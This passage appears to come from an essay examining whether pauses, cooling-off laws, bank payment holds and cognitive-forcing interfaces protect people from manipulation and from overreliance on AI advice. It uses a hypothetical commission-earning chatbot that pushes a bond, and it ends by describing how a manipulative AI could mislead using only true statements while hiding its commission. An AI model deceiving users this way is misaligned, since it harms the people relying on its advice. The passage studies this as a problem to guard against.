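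The sleeper effect can weaken warnings that arrive late. It is largest when someone gets the warning after reading the message and thinking about it carefully, as Marta would if her bank told her about the commission after she had considered the chatbot's pitch. The warning may work very well that day, but a month later she might remember the bond paying 8% and forget why she turned it down. Experiments on the sleeper effect often leave weeks between the two measurements, so it probably isn't a serious problem for an overnight hold. It matters more for long pauses, and repeating the warning just before the final decision should help.

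Interruptions can help the persuader much sooner. In *Persuasion, Interrupted* (2015), Kupor and Tormala briefly interrupted people partway through a persuasive message, then let them continue. These people processed the message more thoroughly than those who received it without a break, and could end up more persuaded. The interruption apparently made them curious about the rest, much as Jessie's promise of "one more thing" did.

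This result partly supports premise 3, because a short break did lead to more thought. But the extra thought was about the persuader's own material, so it should hurt a seller with weak arguments and help a manipulator who invents strong ones.

A break can also make a risky choice feel safer. Kupor, Liu and Amir (2018), in *The Effect of an Interruption on Risk Decisions*, interrupted people while they were making financial choices and found that they took more risk than people who decided without a break. The proposed explanation is that a decision feels more familiar when someone returns to it, which makes her less apprehensive. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the decision look new again after the interruption.

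This is probably the most relevant of the three findings for Marta. If the chat freezes and then shows her the same offer again, she may be less nervous about putting £20,000 into it, although she has learned nothing new about the bond. Her nervousness was reasonable, and it might have led her to look for the catch or keep her money where it was.

These experiments suggest that designers can't assume a short delay is harmless. Designers who add a frozen screen to every large payment in an app should measure whether it makes people more cautious or less. The experiments tested brief interruptions, so they don't show that an overnight hold would increase risk-taking.

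### Whether people can decide without thinking

Another argument for delay alone is that people may not need to think about a decision during the pause, because their minds keep working on it while they do something else. People sometimes give up on a crossword clue and have the answer come to them later, which makes this seem plausible.

Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) made a bold version of this claim in *On Making the Right Choice*. In one experiment, people read descriptions of four imaginary cars, then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams before choosing one. Those who thought about the cars were more likely to pick the best one when each car had only four features, but those who solved anagrams did better when each had twelve. Dijksterhuis and colleagues proposed that conscious thought can handle only a little information at once, while unconscious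 thought has more capacity and so weighs many features better.

If this were right, a pause would improve complicated decisions even if people spent it on something else. Marta could then decide better by going to the cinema than by studying the terms of the bond, and premise 3 would hardly matter.

Later experiments gave mixed results, which could mean that the effect appears only under certain conditions or that the early results were flukes. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) tested both possibilities. They ran a new experiment with 399 people under the conditions thought most favorable to the effect, and found no advantage for distraction. Their meta-analysis of earlier research showed that the reported advantages came from small studies. Small studies often produce large differences by chance, and the ones that do are more likely to be published, so together they can suggest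 an effect that doesn't exist.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no reliable support for the claim that distraction leads to better decisions than deliberation, but they did not show that distraction is harmful. Someone who goes to the cinema before choosing a bond may come back calmer, and a false deadline may pass while she is out, but she will still have to compare the bonds' terms herself.

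## Waiting periods in consumer law, banking and apps

Legislators and regulators have for decades imposed pauses on decisions in which people have their own money at stake, and these pauses may last for days. Some rules give a buyer the right to withdraw after she has agreed, but the sale stands unless she acts. If Marta bought the bond with this right and then forgot about it, she would still own the bond. Other rules impose an automatic wait, which delays the decision whether or not the buyer asks for it.

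### The right to cancel

The best-known American example is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Cooling-Off Rule. According to the FTC's summary, buyers may cancel a door-to-door sale worth more than $25 within three business days, and the seller must tell them about this right. The definition of "door-to-door" in the FTC's *16 CFR Part 429* includes sales made in rented halls and during home visits that the buyer requested. The current text in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, also requires the seller to provide a completed receipt or contract in the language of the sales pitch.

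The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive gives people 14 days to withdraw from most purchases they make online, by telephone or on the doorstep, without giving a reason. An amendment adopted in 2023 requires online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their websites from June 2026, which should make cancelling easier.

Few Americans seem to use their right to cancel a contract during a cooling-off period. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that have to offer this right, and they reported that customers rarely cancelled. Only five said they lost more than 10% of their customers this way, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014).

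Most buyers may be satisfied. They may also not know about the right to cancel, never get round to using it, or feel committed once they have signed. Sovern suggested another explanation in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), which is that sellers may offer better deals when they know buyers can cancel. In that case, the right also helps people who never use it. He added that it might not be doing any good.

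These explanations call for different remedies. If buyers don't know about the right, a clearer notice should lead more of them to cancel. In Sovern's survey, businesses that told customers about it orally and in writing were more than twice as likely to have cancellations as those that told them only in writing. This suggests that ignorance is part of the problem, although the businesses chose how to inform customers and may have differed in other ways, such as what they sold. Cancellations were still rare among businesses that used both methods, so ignorance is probably not the whole explanation.

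Australian research gives a reason to doubt that satisfaction explains why buyers don't cancel. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that people who had a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. That looks like inertia, and it suggests that asking buyers to confirm a purchase would protect them better than allowing them to cancel it. But commitment is hard to rule out, since people who have signed may avoid looking at alternatives because they want to believe they chose well.

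The right to cancel might even help the seller. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, a 2012 article in a law and economics journal, discusses surprise, reciprocation and consistency as possible side effects. For example, a customer who is surprised to hear that she can cancel may see this as a favour and feel she should return it by buying. She may then decide not to cancel because she wants to be consistent.

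Sovern told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many consumers also don't realise they want to cancel until it is too late. Marta might not discover the five-year lock-in until she needs the money for her roof, long after a three-day or even fourteen-day cancellation period has ended.

### A day's wait before an investment

According to the legal news site JD Supra, British rules since February 2023 have required firms selling certain high-risk investments directly to the public, including unlisted bonds, to wait at least 24 hours after a customer asks to see an offer before showing it to her. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, later extended this to crypto. Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors* reports that the wait applies to people investing with a firm for the first time, and that the FCA justified it by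 citing research that many people regret hasty decisions.

The customer doesn't have the offer during this wait, so she can't spend the day examining its terms. Her excitement about an advertisement may fade, and she may look for information elsewhere, but she won't learn what the offer leaves out just by waiting. Once the firm has shown her the offer, she may be in a hurry again.

The same rules also reduce time pressure more directly by banning incentives to invest. Guidance in the FCA's handbook treats a benefit available only for a fixed period as a likely incentive, so a firm probably couldn't promise Marta a bonus for investing by midnight. If the bond is unlisted and she has never invested with the firm, it should also have made her wait a day before showing her the offer. But both protections depend on the seller following the rules, and a seller that invents deadlines may well ignore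 them.

### Holding a suspicious payment

A bank can pause a payment without the seller's cooperation. British banks normally have to get money to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, they have been allowed up to 72 more hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, according to an official memorandum published by Better Regulation. The bank must form this suspicion by the end of the first business day and hold the payment no longer than it needs to decide whether to make it (FIN, *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October*, 2024).

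*The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, a government policy note, says banks may use the hold when they need more time to contact the customer or relevant third parties. EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* reports that the minister responsible hoped this pause would "break the fraudster's spell".

Singapore relies more on a fixed threshold. Since 15 October 2025, its major retail banks have held or blocked digital transfers that would take more than half of an account's balance within 24 hours. Malay Mail (2025) reports that the rule covers current and savings accounts with at least S$50,000, so Marta's £20,000 would be well below that minimum. Regulators call it a "cognitive break", according to Fintech News Singapore (2025).

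Customers can't opt out of the safeguards, according to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*. They also can't approve a transfer in advance, although the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs on banks' enhanced fraud surveillance safeguards against rapid account draining* (2025) lists exemptions such as regular payments and many bills. Fintech News Singapore explains that if a bank holds a transfer, it notifies the customer, who has 24 hours to cancel before the bank automatically releases the money. The wait is automatic, but the customer must act to stop the payment, as with a right to withdraw.

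A waiting period works well against thieves. Singapore requires a 12-hour wait after somebody activates a digital security token, during which the customer can't do certain things with the account, according to CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*. If a thief has stolen a customer's password and activated his own token, she has 12 hours to notice, and she will object if she does. A manipulated customer, however, is making the payment herself and wants it to go through.

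### Coaching and contact with a third person

If a victim still believes the fraudster, she will not cancel the transfer, and he can use the wait to keep her convinced. A fraudster posing as a police officer, for example, can tell her that the bank will probably hold the transfer because its own staff are under investigation. He can tell her to say that the money is for a new kitchen, and warn her that discussing the case with anyone would be a crime. When the bank does hold the transfer, this seems to confirm his story. A longer wait gives him more time to reassure her and rehearse her answers with her.

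A bank employee can protect a customer in ways that a waiting period alone can't. The employee can explain that the police never ask people to move their savings to a "safe account", or warn that other customers have reported the account about to be paid. The employee can also ask questions the fraudster didn't prepare the victim for, such as which builder is fitting the kitchen that the payment is supposedly for. And the employee can become suspicious when the victim isn't, since a victim who suspects nothing has no reason to use the waiting period to check the story.

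Banks' own accounts support this to some extent. Those interviewed for Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) said their specialist teams often had to talk to customers directly to interrupt a scam and get them to reconsider the payment. But these accounts don't show how many victims would have changed their minds if the bank had held the payment without calling. To find out, a bank could hold a large number of suspicious payments and call a random half of the customers.

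### What official figures show about payment holds

In June 2026, a member of Parliament asked the Treasury how often banks had used the extra 72 hours in 2025 and how much attempted fraud this had interrupted. In *Payments* (2026), the minister Rachel Blake replied that the Treasury does not collect this data.

The consultancy Frontier Economics carried out its evaluation for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). It examined the rule that, since October 2024, has made banks refund eligible victims up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making a payment. A Frontier Economics presentation lists the law on delayed payments as outside the evaluation's scope. The results are still relevant because the refund rule gave banks a reason to prevent fraud, and some did so partly by holding payments.

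In the first year of the refund rule, the value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Frontier Economics credits the rule with at least part of the fall, but it can't say how much payment holds contributed. One firm introduced holds for riskier payments together with new machine-learning models, clearer checks of the recipient's name, more warnings and closer monitoring of incoming money. It reported losses about 50% below its forecast, which could be due to any of these changes or to a pessimistic forecast.

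Even the overall fall calls for some caution. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that losses to this kind of fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. The two figures differ partly because Frontier Economics dated each scam by when the payment was made, while the industry, according to its trade body UK Finance (2026), uses the date the bank closed the claim. UK Finance also says that the industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen cards, in 2025, but we can infer little from this about whether banks can stop customers from paying a fraudster.

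Some fraud may also have moved to international payments, which the refund rule does not cover. Losses on these payments rose from an estimated £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If all of that increase were displaced fraud, it would offset more than half of the £73 million. Frontier Economics can't estimate how much of it was displaced, and the two figures are not directly comparable because the scams are dated differently in each.

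Its estimate of the fall also counts only scams that victims reported within six months, so it is less likely to include slow ones. A company that represents victims told Frontier Economics that 594 people with investment fraud cases had taken 18 months on average to report them. These people are the company's own clients and may not be typical. But a 72-hour hold ends far too early for somebody who takes months to become suspicious, unless the bank tells her something new.

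The effect on honest customers is even less clear. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had made some payments slower or more awkward, mainly risky ones such as crypto and international transfers. It found limited evidence of wider harm, but the evidence available to it was also limited, and its summary gives no figure for how many honest payments banks delayed. A survey for the PSR found that British consumers are willing to accept slightly slower payments to keep their money safe, though they might answer differently if a house deposit were held up for three days.

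In Singapore, customers have complained about delays to genuine transfers. Banks apply the hold even when customers move money to their own accounts at other banks, because they can't verify who owns those accounts, according to Fintech News Singapore.

### Delays that change behaviour without a manipulator

Research on the phone app "one sec" shows more clearly what a wait does, because it tested the parts of a pause separately. People install one sec to cut down on other apps, such as social media. When they try to open one of these, a pop-up makes them wait briefly, shows a message encouraging them to think, and offers to close that app.

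Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. Users abandoned 36% of their attempts to open the apps they had chosen to limit, and by the end they were opening those apps 57% less. Because the second figure is larger, they must also have tried to open the apps less often.

The researchers then tested the three features separately in an online experiment with 500 people. The option to turn back had the largest effect. The delay also helped by itself, but the message made no clear difference. This is some evidence that a delay alone can change behaviour. It is less encouraging for premise 3, because the message was the feature meant to make people think.

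Payment screens could copy one sec's most effective feature by making "cancel" as easy to press as "continue". But people who install one sec have already decided to use certain apps less, and the pop-up helps them act on that decision. Marta has made no such decision about the bond, so a cancel button would help her only if she already had doubts.

Waiting periods for handguns have much higher stakes. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used changes in American state laws between 1970 and 2014 to compare trends in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait, typically of two to seven days, with trends elsewhere. The waits were associated with 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 a year in an average state, and with 7–11% fewer gun suicides.

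States that adopt waiting periods may differ from other states in ways that also affect violence. The researchers therefore looked separately at 1994 to 1998, when a federal law imposed a five-day wait on 19 states. Gun homicides again fell by 17%, and gun suicides by 6%. The suicide result was less reliable and did not hold up in the long-run data when the researchers allowed each state its own trend.

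Other researchers disagree about which deaths the waits prevent. According to UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates*, delays reduced suicides but not homicides. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated that waits lower gun homicides by 1% and gun suicides by 2% from the fifth year after they become law. Its 95% interval for homicides runs from a 13% reduction to a 14% increase, which excludes the 17% reduction that Luca and colleagues found. The effect is therefore much less certain than their paper alone suggests.

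If handgun waiting periods do save lives, it is probably because anger and suicidal impulses pass, much as anger seems to in laboratory bargaining games. The buyer only has to be without a gun during the most dangerous days, even if he never weighs any arguments or decides against owning one. The handgun evidence may therefore be of little use for judging whether pauses prevent frauds in which the manipulator stays in touch and keeps the victim afraid or excited.

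### When a pause is worth its cost

Any pause that applies to everyone delays many honest decisions for each manipulated one. Let p be the chance that a decision is manipulated, q the share of manipulated decisions that the pause reverses, and L the loss it prevents in each of those cases. If c is the average cost of a pause, including staff time, inconvenience and any good offers that people miss, the pause is worthwhile when:

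p × q × L > c

Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is manipulated, that a pause reverses 30% of those, and that each would have cost the payer £2,000. The pause then saves an average of 60p per payment (0.001 × 0.3 × £2,000). It does more harm than good if it costs more than that per payment, and many people would pay more than 60p to avoid waiting a day. But if one payment in 20 is manipulated, the average saving rises to £30.

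A bank can raise p by pausing only suspicious payments. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Of a million payments, 1,000 are manipulated, and each pause costs £2. The bank's software flags 1% of all payments, including half of the manipulated ones.

| | Pause every payment | Pause only flagged payments |
|---|---|---|
| Payments paused | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Manipulated payments among them | 1,000 | 500 |
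| Losses prevented | £600,000 | £300,000 |
| Cost of the pauses | £2,000,000 | £20,000 |
| Net result | −£1,400,000 | +£280,000 |

Targeting the pauses turns a large net loss into a gain, but it lets half of the manipulated payments through. The bank therefore prevents only half as much fraud as it would by pausing every payment. Of the customers it stops, 19 in 20 are making legitimate payments, which helps explain why people complain even about well-targeted holds.

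The test also shows when a phone call is worth its extra cost. Suppose a silent hold costs £1 and reverses 5% of manipulated payments, while a hold with a call costs £12 and reverses 30%. For flagged payments, the silent hold prevents £5 of losses on average, a net gain of £4, and the call prevents £30, a net gain of £18. If the bank paused every payment, both would lose money, the call much more.

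q is the hardest number to find. It should count only decisions that the pause changed, which excludes customers who would have cancelled anyway. It could even be negative if coming back to an offer makes it feel more familiar and less risky, as Kupor, Liu and Amir's research suggests it might.

Fraudsters can also adapt to a threshold they know. In Singapore, a fraudster could ask a victim for 45% of her savings today and 45% of the rest after 24 hours, and neither transfer would trigger the hold. A publicly known threshold may therefore catch fewer frauds over time.

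The size and permanence of the loss matter as much as suspicion does. If Marta could get her money back next week at no cost, L would be close to zero and a pause would have little value. But she could lose all £20,000 if the bond failed. Even if only one such payment in 1,000 resulted from manipulation, a pause that reversed 30% of those would be worth up to £6 per payment, ten times as much as in the first example. Her bank might therefore have good reason to call her about a payment this large, even if its software didn't flag it as suspicious.

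## Pauses when an AI adviser is honest but sometimes wrong

Suppose Marta's chatbot earned no commission and aimed only to help her. It would still make mistakes. It might recommend an account for her roof money because it had misread the notice period, and she would lose out if she didn't spot the error. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong.

This problem differs from resisting a seller because most of the advice is good. If Marta became suspicious of everything the chatbot told her, she would avoid its mistakes but also lose its help. A pause is useful only if it helps her tell good advice from bad, or if the bad advice does enough harm to justify losing some of the good.

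### Hurry and the weight people give to AI advice

Pathologists often have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, usually by eye because counting takes too long. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience, to make this estimate for 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

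The researchers measured reliance on the AI as:

R = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Here I is the expert's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the expert's final estimate. R is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. If her initial estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and her final one is 30%, R is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5.

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017), although 28 people are too few to estimate its size precisely. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, by about 0.06 for each step up in experience (for example, from 5–10 years to 10–15). The countdown raised reliance by roughly the same amount.

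The formula ignores the direction in which an expert's estimate moves. If the AI said 40%, an expert who goes from 20% to 10% gets an R of 0.25, although she has moved away from its advice. Some of the movement is probably ordinary inconsistency between two sessions, which time pressure may increase. But a second analysis that accounts for direction had a similar result. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

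Relying on the AI may have made up for some of the time the experts lost. When they worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. When they had the AI, the countdown raised it only from 11.7 to 12.2. The difference between these two increases could be due to chance.

The averages don't show some of the harm. Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing the AI's estimate. In only 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong switched to the correct side. The harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown (19 each). Their errors were larger under the countdown (27.8 points on average, against 19.4), but with so few cases,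 a handful of bad estimates could explain the difference.

An earlier paper, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), compared ways of giving the advice in two experiments. People chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine for about 60% of the aliens, a weaker but effective one for 20%, and a wrong one for 20%. Overreliance was the share of the weaker and wrong recommendations that people followed.

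The larger experiment had 316 participants. Some saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle, while others had to answer first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. About half worked with timers on the screen, one of which recommended taking no more than 60 seconds per alien. In the table, the best medicine scores 100, the weaker one 50 and a wrong one 0. The AI alone would have scored about 70.

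| Help from the AI | Overreliance without timers | Overreliance with timers | Score without timers | Score with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 41% | 59% | 77 | 74 |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 76 |
| None | – | – | 66 | 51 |

The timers clearly increased overreliance when people saw the advice immediately. When people had to answer before seeing it, the increase was smaller and could be due to chance. Answering first reduced overreliance when people were hurried, but made no clear difference when they had plenty of time. It also took longer, at 55 seconds per alien instead of 41.

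The hurried people had good reason to follow the AI. Under the timers, people without an AI did 15 points worse, while people with either kind of help did only 3 points worse. Someone who has to decide quickly and has a fairly good adviser may do best to follow it and accept a few extra mistakes.

The smaller experiment, with 159 people, switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Overreliance on advice shown immediately rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under the timers kept working fast after the timers were gone. If people get into the habit of hurrying this quickly, removing a deadline may not make them as careful as they were before it.

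Hurry doesn't always make people rely more on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people first gave their own answer and then had little time to revise it. The short deadline usually made them rely on the AI less. Perhaps hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they have first, whether it came from the AI or themselves.

### Making people think before they accept advice

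Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors' snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, which started the research on cognitive forcing in this field. They suspected that people decide whether to follow an AI from a general impression of its competence, and rarely examine each recommendation. This would explain why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. If people don't read an explanation closely, its mere presence can make the AI look more competent.

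The researchers recruited 260 people online and kept 199. Most of those they dropped had repeatedly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that source, such as rice, and suggested replacing an ingredient that had few carbohydrates.

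Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and a short explanation, with or without a statement of how confident the AI was. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to click a button to ask for the advice, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image. Another group had no AI.

These are the results for the meals in which the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates:

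| Condition | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake | Made a different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanations | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| No AI | 49% | – | – |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people would still have done much better on these meals without the AI. Many who followed the AI's mistake must have been able to avoid it, since the main source was visible in the photograph and about half of the unaided group found it.

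The benefit is less clear for the whole task, which also required choosing a good replacement. When the AI was wrong, people got both parts right in 9% of decisions with forcing, 3% with plain explanations and 18% without AI. People followed the AI's full suggestion in 26% of cases with forcing and 30% without forcing, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't establish whether the 30-second wait worked as well as deciding first. The three designs did not differ significantly, but each participant tried only two of several interfaces, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between two designs. The overall benefit is for the three designs combined, and deciding first could have produced most of it.

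The wait also differed from a bare delay because people had a photograph and a question in front of them and knew they would soon see an answer to compare with their own. Buçinca and colleagues expected them to use the time to form a guess. People may have done this, but in the experiments on reasoning puzzles without an AI, those who had to wait 10 or 20 seconds did no better than those who answered at their own pace.

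### The price of rejecting good advice

Although forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it did not improve performance overall. Across all the meals, people found the main source of carbohydrates 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with plain explanations and 42% without AI.

A little arithmetic suggests why. Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, B a person's accuracy in those cases and G her accuracy when the AI is right. Her overall accuracy is:

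(1 − e) × G + e × B

With e at 25%, the published averages imply that G was about 72% for plain explanations and 67% for forcing. These figures are rough because the averages are rounded and come from a statistical model. Forcing raised performance by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the other three quarters, for a net gain of one point across all meals.

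On these figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (5/24). It would lower accuracy by almost 4 points if the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, and raise it by 7 points if the AI were wrong in half. The calculation assumes that people treat a good AI and a poor one alike, which they probably don't, and the 5-point loss could be partly due to chance. Still, it suggests that the case for making people stop and think gets weaker as AI advice gets better, at least if all mistakes are equally harmful.

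Following a bad recommendation and missing a good one usually don't do equal harm. If following a bad one does ten times as much harm, as it might when the recommendation ties up Marta's savings for five years, the error rate above which pauses help falls from 21% to under 3%. An interface could therefore answer without a pause when she asks how to categorise a restaurant bill, but make her write down her own answer before it recommends an investment. Buçinca and colleagues similarly propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Banks apply the same logic when they hold only suspicious payments.

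### Later tests of cognitive forcing

People also ask AI systems to carry out longer tasks, and many systems first present a plan that the user is supposed to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on such plans with 214 people. Each participant reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. The researchers put a wrong step in one plan, left an essential step out of another and added irrelevant steps to a third. The drafts for those three tasks repeated the errors.

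After a first look, some participants had to pick a step the AI had proposed and state the assumptions behind it. Others had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group just clicked a button. Everyone then gave feedback on the plan and draft.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. The group that answered it had the lowest overreliance, but it differed significantly only from the group that answered the what-if question, which had the highest. Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked a button. The assumptions question may have reduced overreliance, or the what-if question may have increased it, and the comparison doesn't show which. Asking both questions was not clearly better than asking neither.

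A further analysis contradicts the raw averages in two ways. It gives the assumptions group less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback, although the assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw averages. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, when the raw averages show them doing worse. Both reversals would make sense if the model had counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones. The analysis would then support the question about assumptions, but as published it is weak evidence either way.

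Forcing people to think also failed in an experiment that tried three designs on 373 people judging psychiatric risk. This may be because psychiatric risk is much harder to see than a bowl of rice. Someone who has no good way to check a judgement may gain little from being made to think about it.

On the alien puzzles, deciding first made no clear difference unless people were hurried. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people thought carefully anyway because the puzzles were unfamiliar. Forcing probably helps most when people could catch the error but wouldn't otherwise look for it.

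### What users will put up with

An interface that makes people think must be acceptable to users who want to save effort. In the experiment with meals, people found the forcing designs more complex than plain explanations. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across the conditions with an AI, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse on the meals where it was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings might therefore choose one that leads users to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

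The effect may also depend on how much people enjoy thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants in half by this trait. Among those who enjoyed thinking more, forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that on its own could be due to chance. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the first group clearly improved on the whole task.

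The gap between a 20-point drop and a 13-point drop could well be chance. The keener thinkers also started with more overreliance, partly because the others made more mistakes of their own instead of copying the AI's. The evidence seems firmer that the keener thinkers, despite enjoying hard thought, trusted and liked forcing less than plain explanations, while the other half rated the two about the same.

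A person's past behaviour may predict overreliance better than her personality does. Swaroop and colleagues found only weak links between overreliance and personality traits, including need for cognition, but people who overrelied in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised this group's accuracy from 55% to 70%. It slowed the other participants down without making them more accurate. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but an app could use the finding by asking for a first answer only from users who have accepted several wrong suggestions.

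Chatbots make forcing harder to design, because a conversation has many turns and people can ask for anything. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six versions of a chatbot, each with a different obstacle in every exchange:

- The user had to write at least 20 words, and the reply was about half as long as her message.
- The user had to draft her own answer before the chatbot replied.
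- The reply was readable only while the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard.
- The reply disappeared after 15 seconds, and the user had to move a slider to see it again.
- The chatbot gave one sentence at a time.
- The chatbot replied only with questions.

Twenty-four people wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with each of the six obstacles, as well as one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. All six obstacles increased the workload and the time people took. Writing a paragraph took an average of 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the 20-word minimum. Writing with any of the obstacles took longer, on average, than writing without AI, so the chatbot no longer saved time.

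In return, people felt that the writing was more their own. On a five-point scale, ownership averaged 2.0 with the ordinary chatbot, between 3.0 and 4.3 with the obstacles, and 4.7 without AI. Most of the obstacles also helped people remember what they had written, though drafting an answer first did not. People scored 0.38 out of 1 on recalling their paragraph after using the ordinary chatbot, compared with 0.78 after using the one that only asked questions.

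Chen and Gero did not measure whether people accepted wrong advice, so their results can't show that any of the obstacles reduces overreliance. A user may remember an argument well and feel that it is her own even though the chatbot got the facts wrong.

The experiment is more informative about what annoys people. Hiding the reply after 15 seconds raised frustration about three times as much as asking people to draft an answer first. For one participant, coping with the sudden loss of the text got in the way of developing ideas. The researchers had also tried long waits before each reply, but dropped them before the experiment because they seemed likely to feel like a punishment in a quick back-and-forth. So chatbot users may accept a bare delay less readily than most other pauses, even though it is the easiest to build.

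Some participants also found ways around the obstacles. One reached the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written earlier, so both got their replies without doing the extra thinking. If an app made Marta write down her own view before each recommendation, she might write a careful sentence the first time but only "don't know" by the fifth.

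Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 other people who had tried both kinds of question as well as the plain button, and seven found the plain button the least useful of the three. Some had felt unsure how to begin checking a long draft, and the questions helped them start. But here too, people's preferences didn't reliably predict their results. In the main experiment, people who had answered both kinds of question rated them the most helpful, although they weren't clearly better at catching errors.

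### When waiting makes an answer look better

Waiting for advice gives people time to form their own view, but it can also change how they judge the advice. In a 2026 experiment with 240 people, an AI answered after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People rated the answers that took 9 or 20 seconds as more thoughtful and more useful than those that took 2.

It is natural to take a person's pause as a sign of care. If Marta asked a financial adviser a hard question and he answered instantly, she might suspect that he hadn't considered her case. Some AI systems do spend longer on harder questions, so a wait can be informative. But a designer can easily add a delay to any answer without improving it. If Marta takes the delay as a sign of care, she may check the answer less, though the pause was meant to make her check it more.

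Another 2026 study, of chatbot response times, found no detectable tendency for users to vote for an answer because they had waited longer for it, which is a reason to doubt that the effect is large in ordinary use. The two results may be compatible. People who rate how thoughtful an answer seems may draw on any clue they have, including its speed. When they vote, they may care more about the answer's content, or their irritation at the wait may cancel out its benefit. The effect could also exist but be too small to detect in votes. Neither votes nor ratings of usefulness show whether people follow wrong advice more often after a wait, which is what matters for overreliance.

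The message shown during a pause may matter as much as the pause's length. In the experiment with meals, people who waited read that the AI was processing the image, which suggests that the machine was doing the work. The three forcing designs received similar trust ratings, so there was no sign that this message raised trust, but the experiment was too small to rule it out. The screen could instead show the question "What would you choose?" for the same 30 seconds. Comparing the two messages, with some good and some bad advice after each, would show whether people use the wait to think or just become more impressed by the answer.

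### Why honest mistakes are an easier test

In the experiments described so far, the AI's errors were unintentional. Several features of these experiments would change if the AI chose its words to mislead.

Anyone who looked could easily find the AI's mistakes in the meal experiment, because the photograph showed the ingredient it had missed. The aliens' symptoms and the treatment rules were on the screen too. An honest AI makes some mistakes like these, but a manipulative one would avoid them. It could make only true statements about Marta's bond and leave out the commission, so careful reading would reveal no errors.

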